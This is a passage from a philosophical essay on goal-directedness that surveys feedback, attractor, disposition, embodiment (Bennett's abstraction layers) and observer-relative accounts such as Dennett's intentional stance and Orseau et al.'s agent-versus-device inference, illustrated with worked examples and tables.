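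The condition also depends on what people know. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, a former student of Nagel's, points out in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) that Nagel accepted a test based on known laws. In 1961 Nagel had already observed that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed that everything sought its natural place. He left open whether the modern distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, which is a large concession for a view that is supposed to find goals in how things are organised.

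Other defenders exclude the marble by requiring negative feedback. A thermostat has a part that detects the temperature and controls a separate source of heat, while nothing in the marble detects its distance from the bottom. This requirement fits most people's judgement about the two, but it again excludes the snake's strike.

A third option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only very slightly, because it compensates for one sort of disturbance in one way, and only inside its bowl. A falcon copes with many sorts in many ways. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been comfortable with this kind of conclusion, since in 1950 they counted a magnetic compass and a loaded roulette wheel as purposeful. The position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the marble strikes most people as having no goal at all.

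### Fields and attractors

The biologist Daniel McShea also treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and proposes how things come to be plastic and persistent. On his account, a goal-directed thing is inside a larger field that directs it. A bacterium swimming towards food, for example, is inside a chemical gradient much larger than itself. If a current knocks it sideways, it is still in the gradient, which again guides it towards the food. Similarly, a torpedo can home in on a ship from anywhere the sound of the ship's engines reaches.

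This explains how a bacterium can keep correcting its course without representing its destination. It also means that much of what directs the bacterium is outside its body, although the bacterium must still be able to respond to the gradient.

The account fits less well when nothing from the goal reaches the searcher. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was orbiting closer to the sun than Mercury. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Vulcan didn't exist, so no field spreading out from it can have guided their search. One could place the field inside the astronomers instead, perhaps by saying that a lasting desire to find the planet directed their more fleeting thoughts. But a desire for a particular discovery is very close to the represented goal that this view was meant to do without.

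Francis Heylighen, who works on complex systems, identifies goals with attractors. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from any of the surrounding states, which make up the attractor's *basin*. A simple example is d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − *x*\*), where *x* is the current state, *x*\* is the attractor and *k* is a positive number that sets the speed of return. A system that starts at *x*₀ is at *x*\* + (*x*₀ − *x*\*)*e*^(−*kt*) after time *t*, so its distance from the attractor shrinks by the same proportion in each equal interval of time. If *x*\* is 37 °C and *k* is 0.5 per hour, a temperature of 39 °C falls to about 38.2 °C after one hour and 37.7 °C after two. A system with an attractor is plastic because it converges on the attractor from different points in the basin, and persistent because it returns after any push that leaves it inside the basin.

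A marble sliding back to the bottom of a bowl of honey obeys nearly the same equation, so having an attractor can't be sufficient. Heylighen's version therefore concerns attractors far from equilibrium, which a system can maintain only by using energy. In a room at 20 °C, a living body stays at 37 °C by burning food. A dead body cools to 20 °C and stays there without using energy, like the marble at the bottom of the bowl. This requirement separates the woman from the marble. But a candle flame also meets it, since it burns fuel and recovers its shape after a draught, and few people would say that a flame is aiming at anything.

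### The cat and the missing mouse

Vulcan illustrates a wider problem, that systems can pursue goals they never reach. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. This cat hasn't reached a mouse by any route, let alone by several, and a mouse that isn't there can't send it any signals. Its behaviour also doesn't show that it is waiting for a mouse, as we assume, rather than for a bowl of cream.

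A natural reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, and would keep chasing if the mouse ran. Sommerhoff's definition already has this form, because it concerns what would have happened if the earlier event had been different. Nagel similarly claimed that if more water had entered our blood, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have responded differently. The reply also works for Vulcan, since the astronomers would probably have found the planet if it had been there.

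Tugby argues that such claims can't define goal-directedness because they face the same problems as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility or solubility. For example, we might define a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. But the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact. A wire fitted with this device is live until something touches it, even though current would not flow on contact. Similarly, suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then forget the mouse, even though it is waiting for the mouse now.

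We could avoid this by stipulating that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stay the same when the mouse appears. But a system can also fail for reasons outside it. Tugby describes a bird of prey that regularly wounds animals it is trying to kill, because their unusual shadows disorientate it. The bird doesn't change when the prey appears, but it still wouldn't succeed.

The opposite difficulty is that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching for cream. And saying only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it tells us almost nothing, because it would also catch a passing aeroplane unless something prevented it. To make the claim informative, we would have to list everything that could count as an obstacle, and that list is endless.

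Tugby therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a disposition, or *power*, that certain complex systems really have. The power explains what the system would do in various circumstances, rather than just summarising it. Salt in a cupboard is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and a cat can likewise be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse ever comes. Unlike solubility, goal-directed powers are plastic and persistent. They can operate from different starting points, and a system that has one can find a way to exercise it despite obstacles.

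Philosophers who believe in such powers disagree about what it means for a power to be directed at something. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about a thing that doesn't exist. Others treat it as a relation between properties, or as a basic fact that we can't explain in other terms. In this paper, Tugby sets out these options without choosing between them. None of these options fulfils the earlier hope of explaining goals without mentioning ends, because a power is by its nature a power to produce a certain result.

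This allows for failure, but it may not settle what the cat is doing. The crouching cat has dispositions both to catch mice and to drink cream. Tugby could say that it is exercising only the first, but we would still want to know what makes that true.

Tugby also acknowledges that impossible goals are a problem. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Hobbes was certainly trying to do it, but it is hard to see how he could have had a power to do something impossible.

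### Which end state is the goal?

Successful behaviour can also leave the goal ambiguous. When a falcon catches a vole, the chase ends with the vole dead, the falcon on the ground and one vole fewer in the field. The falcon reaches all three states from many starting points and despite many obstacles. If plastic and persistent behaviour towards an outcome were enough to make that outcome a goal, all three would be goals.

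An experimenter can separate some of these outcomes by changing the circumstances. If the falcon takes meat from the top of a post just as readily, it probably wasn't trying to reach the ground. If it also takes voles that are already dead, killing them was probably a means to eating them. A defender of the view can say that the goal is whatever the behaviour still brings about when we vary everything else.

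This works well in many cases but doesn't always give a single answer. An experimenter may be unable to separate an outcome from its immediate consequences, for example swallowing a vole from having it in the stomach. Okasha thinks convention partly determines which step in a causal chain counts as *the* function of a behaviour, and probably also which counts as its goal. The choice matters little when the steps are close together. It matters more for the bird that always wounds, because its behaviour reliably brings about wounding, and the experimenter's rule would make that the goal.

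The view therefore needs something to pick out the end. A system is plastic or persistent only with respect to some outcome, so we can't apply either test until we have a candidate outcome. It doesn't follow that every goal-directed system must represent its goal. When a body keeps its temperature near 37 °C, we can usually identify the end by disturbing the body in different ways and seeing what it restores. For the cat, Hobbes and the bird that always wounds, behaviour isn't enough to identify the end, and the missing fact is probably something inside them.

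Some defenders of the view have accepted this. The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system contains a representation of its goal, and that a thermostat's dial is one. A thermostat set to 20 °C would then have 20 °C as its goal even if a fault kept the room at 26 °C. Tugby doubts that such simple devices literally represent anything. Beni and Friston reserve a more sophisticated kind of goal for systems that can model the consequences of their own actions, which include people but not the weather. Such a goal is an intended future state that may never come about. If the cat can model the consequences of its actions, this could explain why it is waiting for a mouse and not for cream, although either would make it pounce.

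## The view that a body alone makes a system goal-directed

Suppose a robot in a maze can sense a nearby wall or an open path, and can move forward or turn right, but can't turn left. Nobody has programmed it yet. It doesn't represent an exit or adjust its behaviour to reach one, so neither a represented goal nor flexible behaviour could make it goal-directed. Michael Timothy Bennett, who uses a similar robot as an example, thinks a body like this is already goal-directed.

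Bennett uses the term *abstraction layer* for a body or machine, described by everything that can happen in it. In a 2023 paper later published as *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, he writes that an abstraction layer is "already goal directed in the sense that it constrains what might ...". In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, he writes that "Hardware is goal-directed, just like software is", and adds that some hardware is better for some tasks. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025) calls embodiment inherently goal-directed because a body is biased towards some goals over others.

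These remarks contain two claims, that a body rules things out and that it favours particular goals. A body could presumably rule things out without favouring particular goals. To see how Bennett connects the two claims, we need his formal definitions, which give "constrains what might be described" an exact meaning.

### States, facts and statements

Bennett starts with *states*. A state is the whole world at one moment, and he assumes nothing about it except that it differs from other states. He calls a set of states a *program*. For example, the program "the light is on" is the set of all states in which the light is on, and it is true in each of them. Such a program contains no instructions, so *fact* is a clearer word.

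A body's *vocabulary* is the set of basic facts that it can make true, such as a muscle twitching or a gear shifting. Bennett cites the Bekenstein bound, a result from physics which implies that a bounded system can contain only a finite amount of information. Every body's vocabulary is therefore finite, even if the universe isn't, and excludes most facts.

A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. The robot can make "wall close, turn right" true, but "wall close, turn left" isn't one of its statements, because turning left isn't in its vocabulary. Nothing in the robot has to interpret these statements. Bennett gives the example of a bent knee, which is the fact itself rather than a symbol for it.

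Most statements leave many facts unspecified. "The car is rolling" is true whether or not the brakes work. Adding facts to a statement gives a *completion* of it, such as "the car is rolling downhill and its brakes have failed". The *extension* of a statement is the set of all its completions that the body can realise, including the statement itself. If *v* is the vocabulary, the body's language *L* contains every subset of *v* whose facts share at least one state. The extension of *x*, written *E*(*x*), contains every member of *L* that includes all the facts in *x*.

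### What a NAND gate rules out

A NAND gate is an electronic circuit with two input wires, *a* and *b*, and an output wire, *c*. Each wire is at 0 or 1, and *c* is at 0 only when *a* and *b* are both at 1. Engineers can build a whole computer out of such gates. If we write the values of *a*, *b* and *c* in order, a working gate can be at 001, 011, 101 or 110.

Bennett gives the gate a vocabulary of three facts, *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. These facts have eight combinations, including the empty one, which leaves all three values open. Every combination can be true except the one containing all three facts, because *c* is 0 when *a* and *b* are both 1. The gate's body therefore excludes one of the eight combinations before anyone has used the gate for any purpose.

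This number depends on which facts are chosen. In an AND gate, *c* is at 1 only when *a* and *b* are both at 1. This gate is just as rigid as a NAND gate, since its inputs determine its output. But with the same three facts, it excludes no combination of them, because all three are true when *a* and *b* are at 1. So by this count, an AND gate is no more restricted than three unconnected switches.

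If we add *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0 to the vocabulary, the difference disappears, and each gate excludes six combinations that three unconnected switches would allow. A defender of Bennett could say that the larger vocabulary is the right one, since the wires can be at 0. His description of a computer's vocabulary, which covers every configuration of its bits, suggests the same. But we still have to decide which facts to count before we can say how restrictive a body is.

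### Giving the gate a task

So far nothing counts as success for the gate. Bennett represents goals with a *task*, a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct. An input is an incomplete description of a situation, and an output is a completion of it. For an organism, the inputs might be circumstances in which it is alive, and the correct outputs those in which it stays alive. Bennett prefers tasks to free-standing goals because he thinks that separating goals from the systems that pursue them repeats the mistake of separating software from hardware.

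Let the gate's only input be "*a* = 1". Its three completions are "*a* = 1" itself, "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1", and "*a* = 1 and *c* = 1". Let "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1" be the only correct output. Someone might want this in order to switch off a lamp connected to *c*.

A *policy* is a statement that restricts which completions of an input are allowed. A policy π is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs, meaning *E*(*I*) ∩ *E*(π) = *O*, where *I* is the set of inputs and *O* the set of correct outputs. We can try each of the gate's seven statements as a policy.

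| Policy | Statements in its extension | Completions of "*a* = 1" that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| the empty statement | 7 | all three |
| *a* = 1 | 3 | all three |
| *b* = 1 | 3 | *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 |
| *c* = 1 | 3 | *a* = 1 and *c* = 1 |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 | 1 | *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 |
| *a* = 1 and *c* = 1 | 1 | *a* = 1 and *c* = 1 |
| *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 | 1 | none |

Two policies are correct for this task, "*b* = 1" and "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1".

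Now suppose we want the lamp on, so we make "*a* = 1 and *c* = 1" the correct output. The gate hasn't changed, but the correct policies are now "*c* = 1" and "*a* = 1 and *c* = 1". The two goals are incompatible, since *b* and *c* can't both be 1 when *a* is 1, yet the same body serves either one.

The gate doesn't serve every goal. Counting some but not all of the three completions as correct gives six possible tasks, and only the two above have a correct policy. For instance, no policy is correct for the task that accepts only "*a* = 1" by itself, because any policy that allows this statement also allows the two fuller ones. The other four tasks are rather artificial, but they give one precise sense to the idea that a body favours some goals over others.

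### Weakness and the utility of a task

The two correct policies for switching the lamp off differ in what Bennett calls *weakness*, which is the number of statements in a policy's extension. "*b* = 1" has a weakness of 3, and "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1" has a weakness of 1. Both policies lead to the same output when the input is "*a* = 1". If the input changes to "*c* = 1", the weaker policy still allows an output, "*b* = 1 and *c* = 1", but the more specific policy allows none, because the three wires can't all be at 1.

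Bennett defines the *utility* of a task as the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. For this task it is 3 − 1 = 2. Utility in this sense measures how much room a system has to choose a policy that will also work elsewhere. Unlike an economist's utility function, it doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers an outcome. The task of switching the lamp on also has a utility of 2, so utility gives us no reason to say that the gate is for one task rather than the other.

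These definitions are mainly part of a theory of learning. Bennett argues that a system given only a few examples of a task should adopt the weakest policy that fits them. His proof that this gives the best chance of learning the full task assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely.

He also tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem and its answer formed an eight-bit string, and each operation had 16 strings. In each trial a program saw some of the 16 and produced two policies that fitted them, the weakest and the one with the shortest description. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest policy recovered all 16 strings in 68 per cent of trials, and the shortest did so in 24 per cent. For multiplication the figures were 46 and 21 per cent. With only six examples of addition, the two policies did about equally badly, at 11 and 10 per cent.

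These experiments don't test whether a body is goal-directed. Both policies used the same vocabulary, so the experiments didn't compare different bodies, and the rules of arithmetic determined in advance what counted as correct. To find out whether different bodies favour different goals, an experimenter would have to vary the vocabulary and keep the learning method the same. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether favouring a goal is the same as being directed at it.

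The outside comments that Bennett discusses are also about learning, and neither counts for or against the claim about bodies. Nora Belrose noticed that his proof miscounted tasks. Bennett calls this a significant error and says he has since corrected it. Gabriel Simmons commented in 2024 on how the framework handles problems with several classes. Bennett replies that an extra fact can distinguish the classes, as Simmons also points out.

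### Is the goal a policy or an outcome?

In the 2023 paper, Bennett calls a correct policy the goal of a task. This makes goals much more like bodies than they are usually taken to be, because both act as constraints. If a body were three unconnected switches, "*a* = 1" would have four completions. The gate's wiring reduces them to three, and the policy "*b* = 1" reduces them to one. If a goal is a constraint of this kind, it seems natural to say that the wiring already performed part of a goal's function.

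But a policy is correct only relative to a set of correct outputs, and the wiring has no correct outputs until a task specifies them. Bennett seems to accept this in the 2023 paper, where he explains that a system is goal-directed in that some outputs are "correct" and treats the choice of correct outputs as arbitrary. The gate fit this description only after we decided what to do with the lamp.

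Bennett's thesis is closer to ordinary usage. In it, he writes that tasks define goals, and he describes two tasks with the same correct outputs but different inputs as the same goal in different circumstances. On this reading, the goal is the outcome, and a policy is a rule for reaching it. This seems better, because if each correct policy were a goal, switching the lamp off would involve two goals, "*b* = 1" and "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1", which lead to different results when the input is "*c* = 1".

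Impossible goals are a problem on either reading. An output has to be a statement, and it must be possible for all the facts in a statement to be true at once. Squaring the circle therefore can't be a correct output, and by these definitions Hobbes didn't have the goal of doing it. We could say that his goal was a similar task he could complete, such as drawing figures that looked right to him, but he wanted to actually square the circle.

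### Restriction as a reason to call a body goal-directed

Bennett has three reasons for calling bodies goal-directed. The most general, which he applies to people, machines and slabs of granite, is that every physical thing restricts what can happen next. A true statement limits the world to states compatible with it, and two true statements limit it to states compatible with both. A rock that falls into a pond, for example, limits what the water can do.

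This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell us what the goal is. The gate's wiring is compatible with a goal of having the lamp on and with a goal of having it off. If the gate's goal is instead whatever its wiring guarantees, namely that the three wires are never all at 1, then the gate can't fail to achieve it. A salmon can fail to reach its stream and a thermostat can fail to hold its set temperature, but nothing can do what its own body makes impossible. If a fault holds *c* at 1 permanently, all three wires can be at 1 together. But by the standard of restriction alone, the faulty gate hasn't failed at anything, because it is now a different body with different restrictions.

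Bennett also argues that every body is optimal for some goal. He uses this to connect goals with bodies, but it resembles Shah's observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If we can find such a goal for every body, then finding one for the robot in the maze doesn't show that the robot is aiming at it.

One possible reply is that a body includes the state of its nervous system as well as its wiring. Bennett counts that state as one of the statements an organism's body makes true, and he describes a plan as a policy that the nervous system realises. This helps explain how the identical twins can pull a rope in opposite directions. Their bodies can do nearly the same things, so they have nearly the same vocabulary, but they are following different policies. The cat at the mousehole could similarly be following a policy for mice rather than one for cream.

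This is a reasonable description of both cases, but it implies that the vocabulary isn't enough. The twins differ in the inner state that directs each of them to a particular outcome. Someone who thinks goal-directedness depends on having a goal could agree with all of this, as long as the inner state needn't be a separate part of the brain.

Restriction does support a weaker claim, that a body limits which goals a system can pursue. Bennett's robot can't turn left or even represent turning left, so no change to its program will make it aim at left turns. He makes the same point about Grid World, a standard AI exercise in which an agent moves around a grid to reach a reward. A machine that runs it needs a vocabulary that covers the agent's position, the reward's position and the possible moves. The vocabulary must also be able to express that the agent has reached the reward, or the goal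 couldn't be described in it.

### Bodies shaped by designers or natural selection

A body might instead be goal-directed because something shaped it for a purpose. Bennett points out that computers follow the rules of logic because people built them to behave physically in ways that match what people expect of logic. The robot in the maze also has its wheels and wall sensors for a purpose.

Natural selection can shape bodies without a designer. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, treats it as a goal-directed process that favours versatility. He argues that because a vocabulary is finite, efficiency requires widely useful policies to take simple forms. In the thesis he compares this to inventing a language with only 100 words, where we would include "hot" and "wet" but not "sultry" because the first two are useful in more situations. If he is right, an animal's vocabulary reflects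 what its ancestors needed to do.

The thesis also describes how one level's policy can become the next level's body. Bennett thinks of the world as a stack of abstraction layers, in which a program depends on a machine and an organ depends on its cells. Each level has a vocabulary and a policy that is correct for some task, and the completions of that policy provide the vocabulary of the level above.

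Suppose an engineer connects wire *b* of a NAND gate permanently to the power supply, so that the policy "*b* = 1" always holds. The policy's three completions, "*b* = 1" by itself, "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1", and "*b* = 1 and *c* = 1", become the basic facts of the next level. With *b* always at 1, the gate is an inverter, so *c* is 0 when *a* is 1, and *c* is 1 when *a* is 0. A later user may think of the inverter as plain hardware, although one of its restrictions exists because the engineer had a goal.

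This seems to be the best case for the word "already" in Bennett's claim. It also allows for failure, which restriction alone did not. If wire *b* comes loose, we can call the inverter defective, because it no longer does what the engineer built it to do.

However, the goal was the engineer's, and a clock doesn't aim at anything just because a clockmaker had a purpose in building it. Suppose also that wire *b* in another NAND gate falls against the power supply by accident. This gate becomes an inverter too, with the same vocabulary and the same restrictions. If only the engineer's inverter is goal-directed, then goal-directedness depends on history, and a body alone isn't enough. If both are, then it must depend on the structure they share, and the engineer's purpose is irrelevant.

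A similar problem arises if an animal's body is directed at survival because natural selection favoured bodies that survived. An exact copy that came about by chance would have the same body without that history. Bennett also wants to explain life rather than assume it, so he looks for a source of purpose older than designers or organisms.

### The cosmic ought

David Hume argued that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Bennett responds that there is no "is", only "ought". He regards the fact that some things exist and others don't as a kind of value judgement, which he calls a cosmic "ought".

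Bennett starts from the claim that change is fundamental, because without differences there would be no separate things. He treats time as the sequence of transitions from one state of the world to the next. Something persists if at least one of its completions is true in every state of such a sequence, as when a cell passes through many conditions but remains a cell. This is weaker than the persistence Nagel and Tugby had in mind, because a thing can persist in Bennett's sense without compensating for disturbances, as a diamond does while it lies in a drawer.

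After many changes, the things that remain are the ones that could withstand them. Bennett sees this as natural selection applied to everything, including atoms and molecules as well as animals. In his view, what lasts is what ought to exist, and everything has the purpose of lasting, imposed on it from outside. He represents such a purpose as an *uninstantiated task*, which isn't tied to any particular vocabulary. Combining it with a body's vocabulary gives the version of the task that the body can express.

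An organism changes itself and its surroundings to stay alive. A rock's missing chips may record past knocks, but the rock doesn't use that record to keep its shape. Bennett thinks learning begins with the effort to stay alive, because a system can't improve at anything until something determines what counts as correct, and for an organism, staying alive determines that. Humans can then build computers that pursue any other standard they choose.

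Much of this is plausible as an account of where goals came from. It is hard to see how there could be creatures that want to find a planet or win at chess if there hadn't first been creatures that stayed alive. But the step from saying that something lasts to saying that it ought to exist is much more doubtful. Granite outlasts ice in a warm room, and we learn nothing more about either by adding that the granite ought to be there. Bennett denies that any fact is free of value, but then we need some other way to separate what merely happens from what a system is aiming at.

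The cosmic ought also gives every body the same purpose, including the slab of granite, so it can't explain why different systems have different goals. Some goals even conflict with that purpose. A homing torpedo, for example, succeeds by blowing itself up. Bennett could trace the torpedo's goal back to the people who built it, and their goals back to the need to survive. That might explain why torpedoes exist, but not what makes this one aim at one ship rather than another nearby.

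*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) treats an organism's body and its goals as separate. It describes an organism by four things: its vocabulary, a task that specifies the behaviour it needs to survive, the policies it is assumed to know, and its preferences among tasks. An organism's body affects what it must do to survive, but if the vocabulary were enough to determine the task, there would be no need to specify the task as well.

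We gave the NAND gate two incompatible tasks in the same vocabulary. Bennett permits this, since he says he can choose any statement a body can make as an input. An organism's task seems less arbitrary, because the organism will die if it fails, whatever anyone calls correct. But the formal definitions would also let us describe the same organism by a task in which dying is the correct output.

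## The view that it depends on how an observer describes the system

Bennett's definitions don't determine whether to describe an organism by a task in which it survives or by one in which it dies. On the fourth view, no further fact about the organism would determine this either. The organism has a goal only in the sense that an observer finds it useful to describe it as having one. The system alone then doesn't determine whether goal-directedness belongs to goals or to means, because the observer decides what to count as the system, its goal and its means.

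One argument for this view is that goals are too easy to find, as Shah's invented utility functions showed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary. One candidate they discuss is Daniel Dennett's principle of usefulness.

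### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical make-up. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online introduction to the idea, gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. In the *design stance*, we assume a thing will do what its makers designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly.

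*The intentional stance*, a university course page, reproduces a story of Dennett's in which a Martian and an Earthling both predict the course of a car. The Earthling expects the driver to stop at a shop for a bottle and then drive on to a certain house. The Martian knows nothing about beliefs and desires, so it calculates every movement, including how the car slows at an intersection and avoids a collision. Both predictions come true, but the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian. The Martian's calculation covers only the actual route, so it also seems to miss that the driver would probably have reached the house by another road if the first had been closed.

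People disagree about what the Earthling has got right. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposing views of belief. One is that whether someone has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus, and an observer can only guess at it. The other is that it is partly a matter of interpretation, like whether she has style or talent. People can take either view of goals too.

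### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a "mild realism" on which beliefs and desires are about as real as centres of gravity, so goals can depend on interpretation without being fictions. He begins with a picture of five black bars, made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, but some of the dots are the wrong colour.

We could send this picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify a dot, so nine exceptions would take 90 bits and the rule a few more. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. If there were so many exceptions that no shorter description existed, there would be no pattern, even if people thought they saw one.

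He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Someone could in principle arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict the computer's next move, an observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognised that it was playing chess could just look for the best move. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray patterns might drift in and break it, but it would take far less work.

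Dennett uses betting to distinguish a real pattern from a fiction. A bettor who predicts people's actions from what they want does far better than chance. Astrologers claim to see patterns in events too, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought such success would be evidence of real beliefs only if matching structures existed in the brain. Dennett thinks this requirement is too strict. Many small processes can together produce an orderly result that none of them represents, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Dennett therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks a system must represent its goal, although he doesn't deny that some systems do.

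Dennett also accepts that two conflicting interpretations of an agent can both predict it well, with no deeper fact to determine which beliefs and desires it really has. This makes him less of a realist than he might seem. Suppose Brown and Jones have each worked out a detailed interpretation of Ella's beliefs and desires. Both predict her well, but they sometimes disagree, even about matters of life and death, and each dismisses his own mistakes as noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find any regularity that would improve his interpretation. Examining Ella's brain just before she acts might favour one man's prediction, but whoever did so would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

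*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves. It proposes a stricter test, which requires that a short program be able to translate the physical system's states into the pattern. This would presumably exclude a rock that "plays chess" only because someone has compiled an enormous table matching its states to moves.

### Computing the probability that a system is an agent

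Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, hold that we can describe every physical system either as an *agent*, which pursues a goal, or as a *device*, which responds mechanically to its inputs. An observer who has watched the system chooses between the two descriptions by calculating how probable each one is.

The device description is better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The agent description is better for a chess program and for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, even though that network only maps positions to moves. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "heat when the room is below the setting", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the setting".

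Let *A* be the probability of the system's observed actions under the agent model, and *D* their probability under the device model. If the observer considers the two models equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives *P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose a robot is heading east along a corridor that bends north, with a charger at the far end. At each step it tries to move in one of four directions. It goes east once and north three times, which is the shortest way to the charger. In our agent model, the robot wants to reach the charger, so at each step it takes the best direction with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30. *A* is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In our device model, the robot repeats its last move with probability 0.7 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.1. *D* is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.034, so the probability that the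 robot is an agent is about 0.95.

Now suppose we think of a better device model, in which the robot goes straight until it reaches a wall and then turns left. If it follows this rule with a probability of 0.9 at each step, *D* equals *A*, and the probability that it is an agent falls to 0.5. This probability falls because we have considered another mechanism, even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

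Orseau and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many models of each kind. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models predicted each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Under the agent models, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The penalties below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities *D* and *A*, so a lower penalty means a higher probability, and a difference of one point means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

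| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |
| Changed balloons on the way, if agents can't switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | almost 0 |
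| Changed balloons on the way, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |

The last two rows describe the same path. Whether the triangle counts as an agent depends entirely on whether the observer's models include agents that can change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

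The result also depends on how the observer weights the device models. If any program can be a device model, one of them can contain a general-purpose planner, and then describing an agent as a device takes a description only a fixed amount longer than describing it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which gives less weight to device models with hidden planners.

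Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the experiments were simple. The experimenters also chose the four possible goals in advance, and the agent models treat mistakes as random slips. An average chess player who loses to a grandmaster is plainly trying to win, but his mistakes come from what he fails to see, so an observer whose model includes only random slips might not recognise his goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. It also holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

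### Maxwell's demon and the boundary of the agent

Orseau and colleagues assume that we already know where the system begins and ends. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that an observer also chooses this boundary, and that the choice can create or remove a goal.

Samengo starts from the plasticity of goal-directed systems. A self-driving car can start anywhere in a city and arrive at the same car park, where we can no longer tell from its position where it started. Its *entropy*, a measure of how many states it could be in, has fallen. Samengo claims that goal-directed behaviour always reduces entropy, and that we can ascribe a goal wherever a system's entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting point can't have disappeared and must have passed to something outside what we are calling the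 system, such as the car's surroundings or a memory that we have left out.

Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so eventually they are all on the left. If there are three molecules, each can start on either side, so there are eight possible starting arrangements, and all eight lead to the same result. If we count only the gas as the system, it has lost three bits of information, and we could say that it "wants" to be on the left.

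However, the demon's memory now records where each molecule started. If we count the demon and its memory as part of the system, the eight starting states lead to eight different final states. That larger system has lost no information, so by Samengo's criterion it has no goal. She concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers and don't exist by themselves.

Samengo's criterion seems too generous. A cup of tea cools to room temperature whether it starts at 60 or 90 °C, and its entropy falls as the heat leaves, but nobody says that the tea is trying to cool. Samengo answers that observers ascribe a goal only when they see no obvious source of the order, or when that source would take too much effort to represent. The description also has to predict well. If the demon sometimes stopped working, an observer who believed that the gas always had the goal of shrinking would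 make wrong predictions at those times. Whether observers ascribe a goal therefore depends largely on whether doing so is useful, as it does for Dennett. The criterion is also too strict in some cases, since it depends on a system usually reaching its goal, and Hobbes tried many times to square the circle without ever succeeding.

### How the boundary affects goals and means

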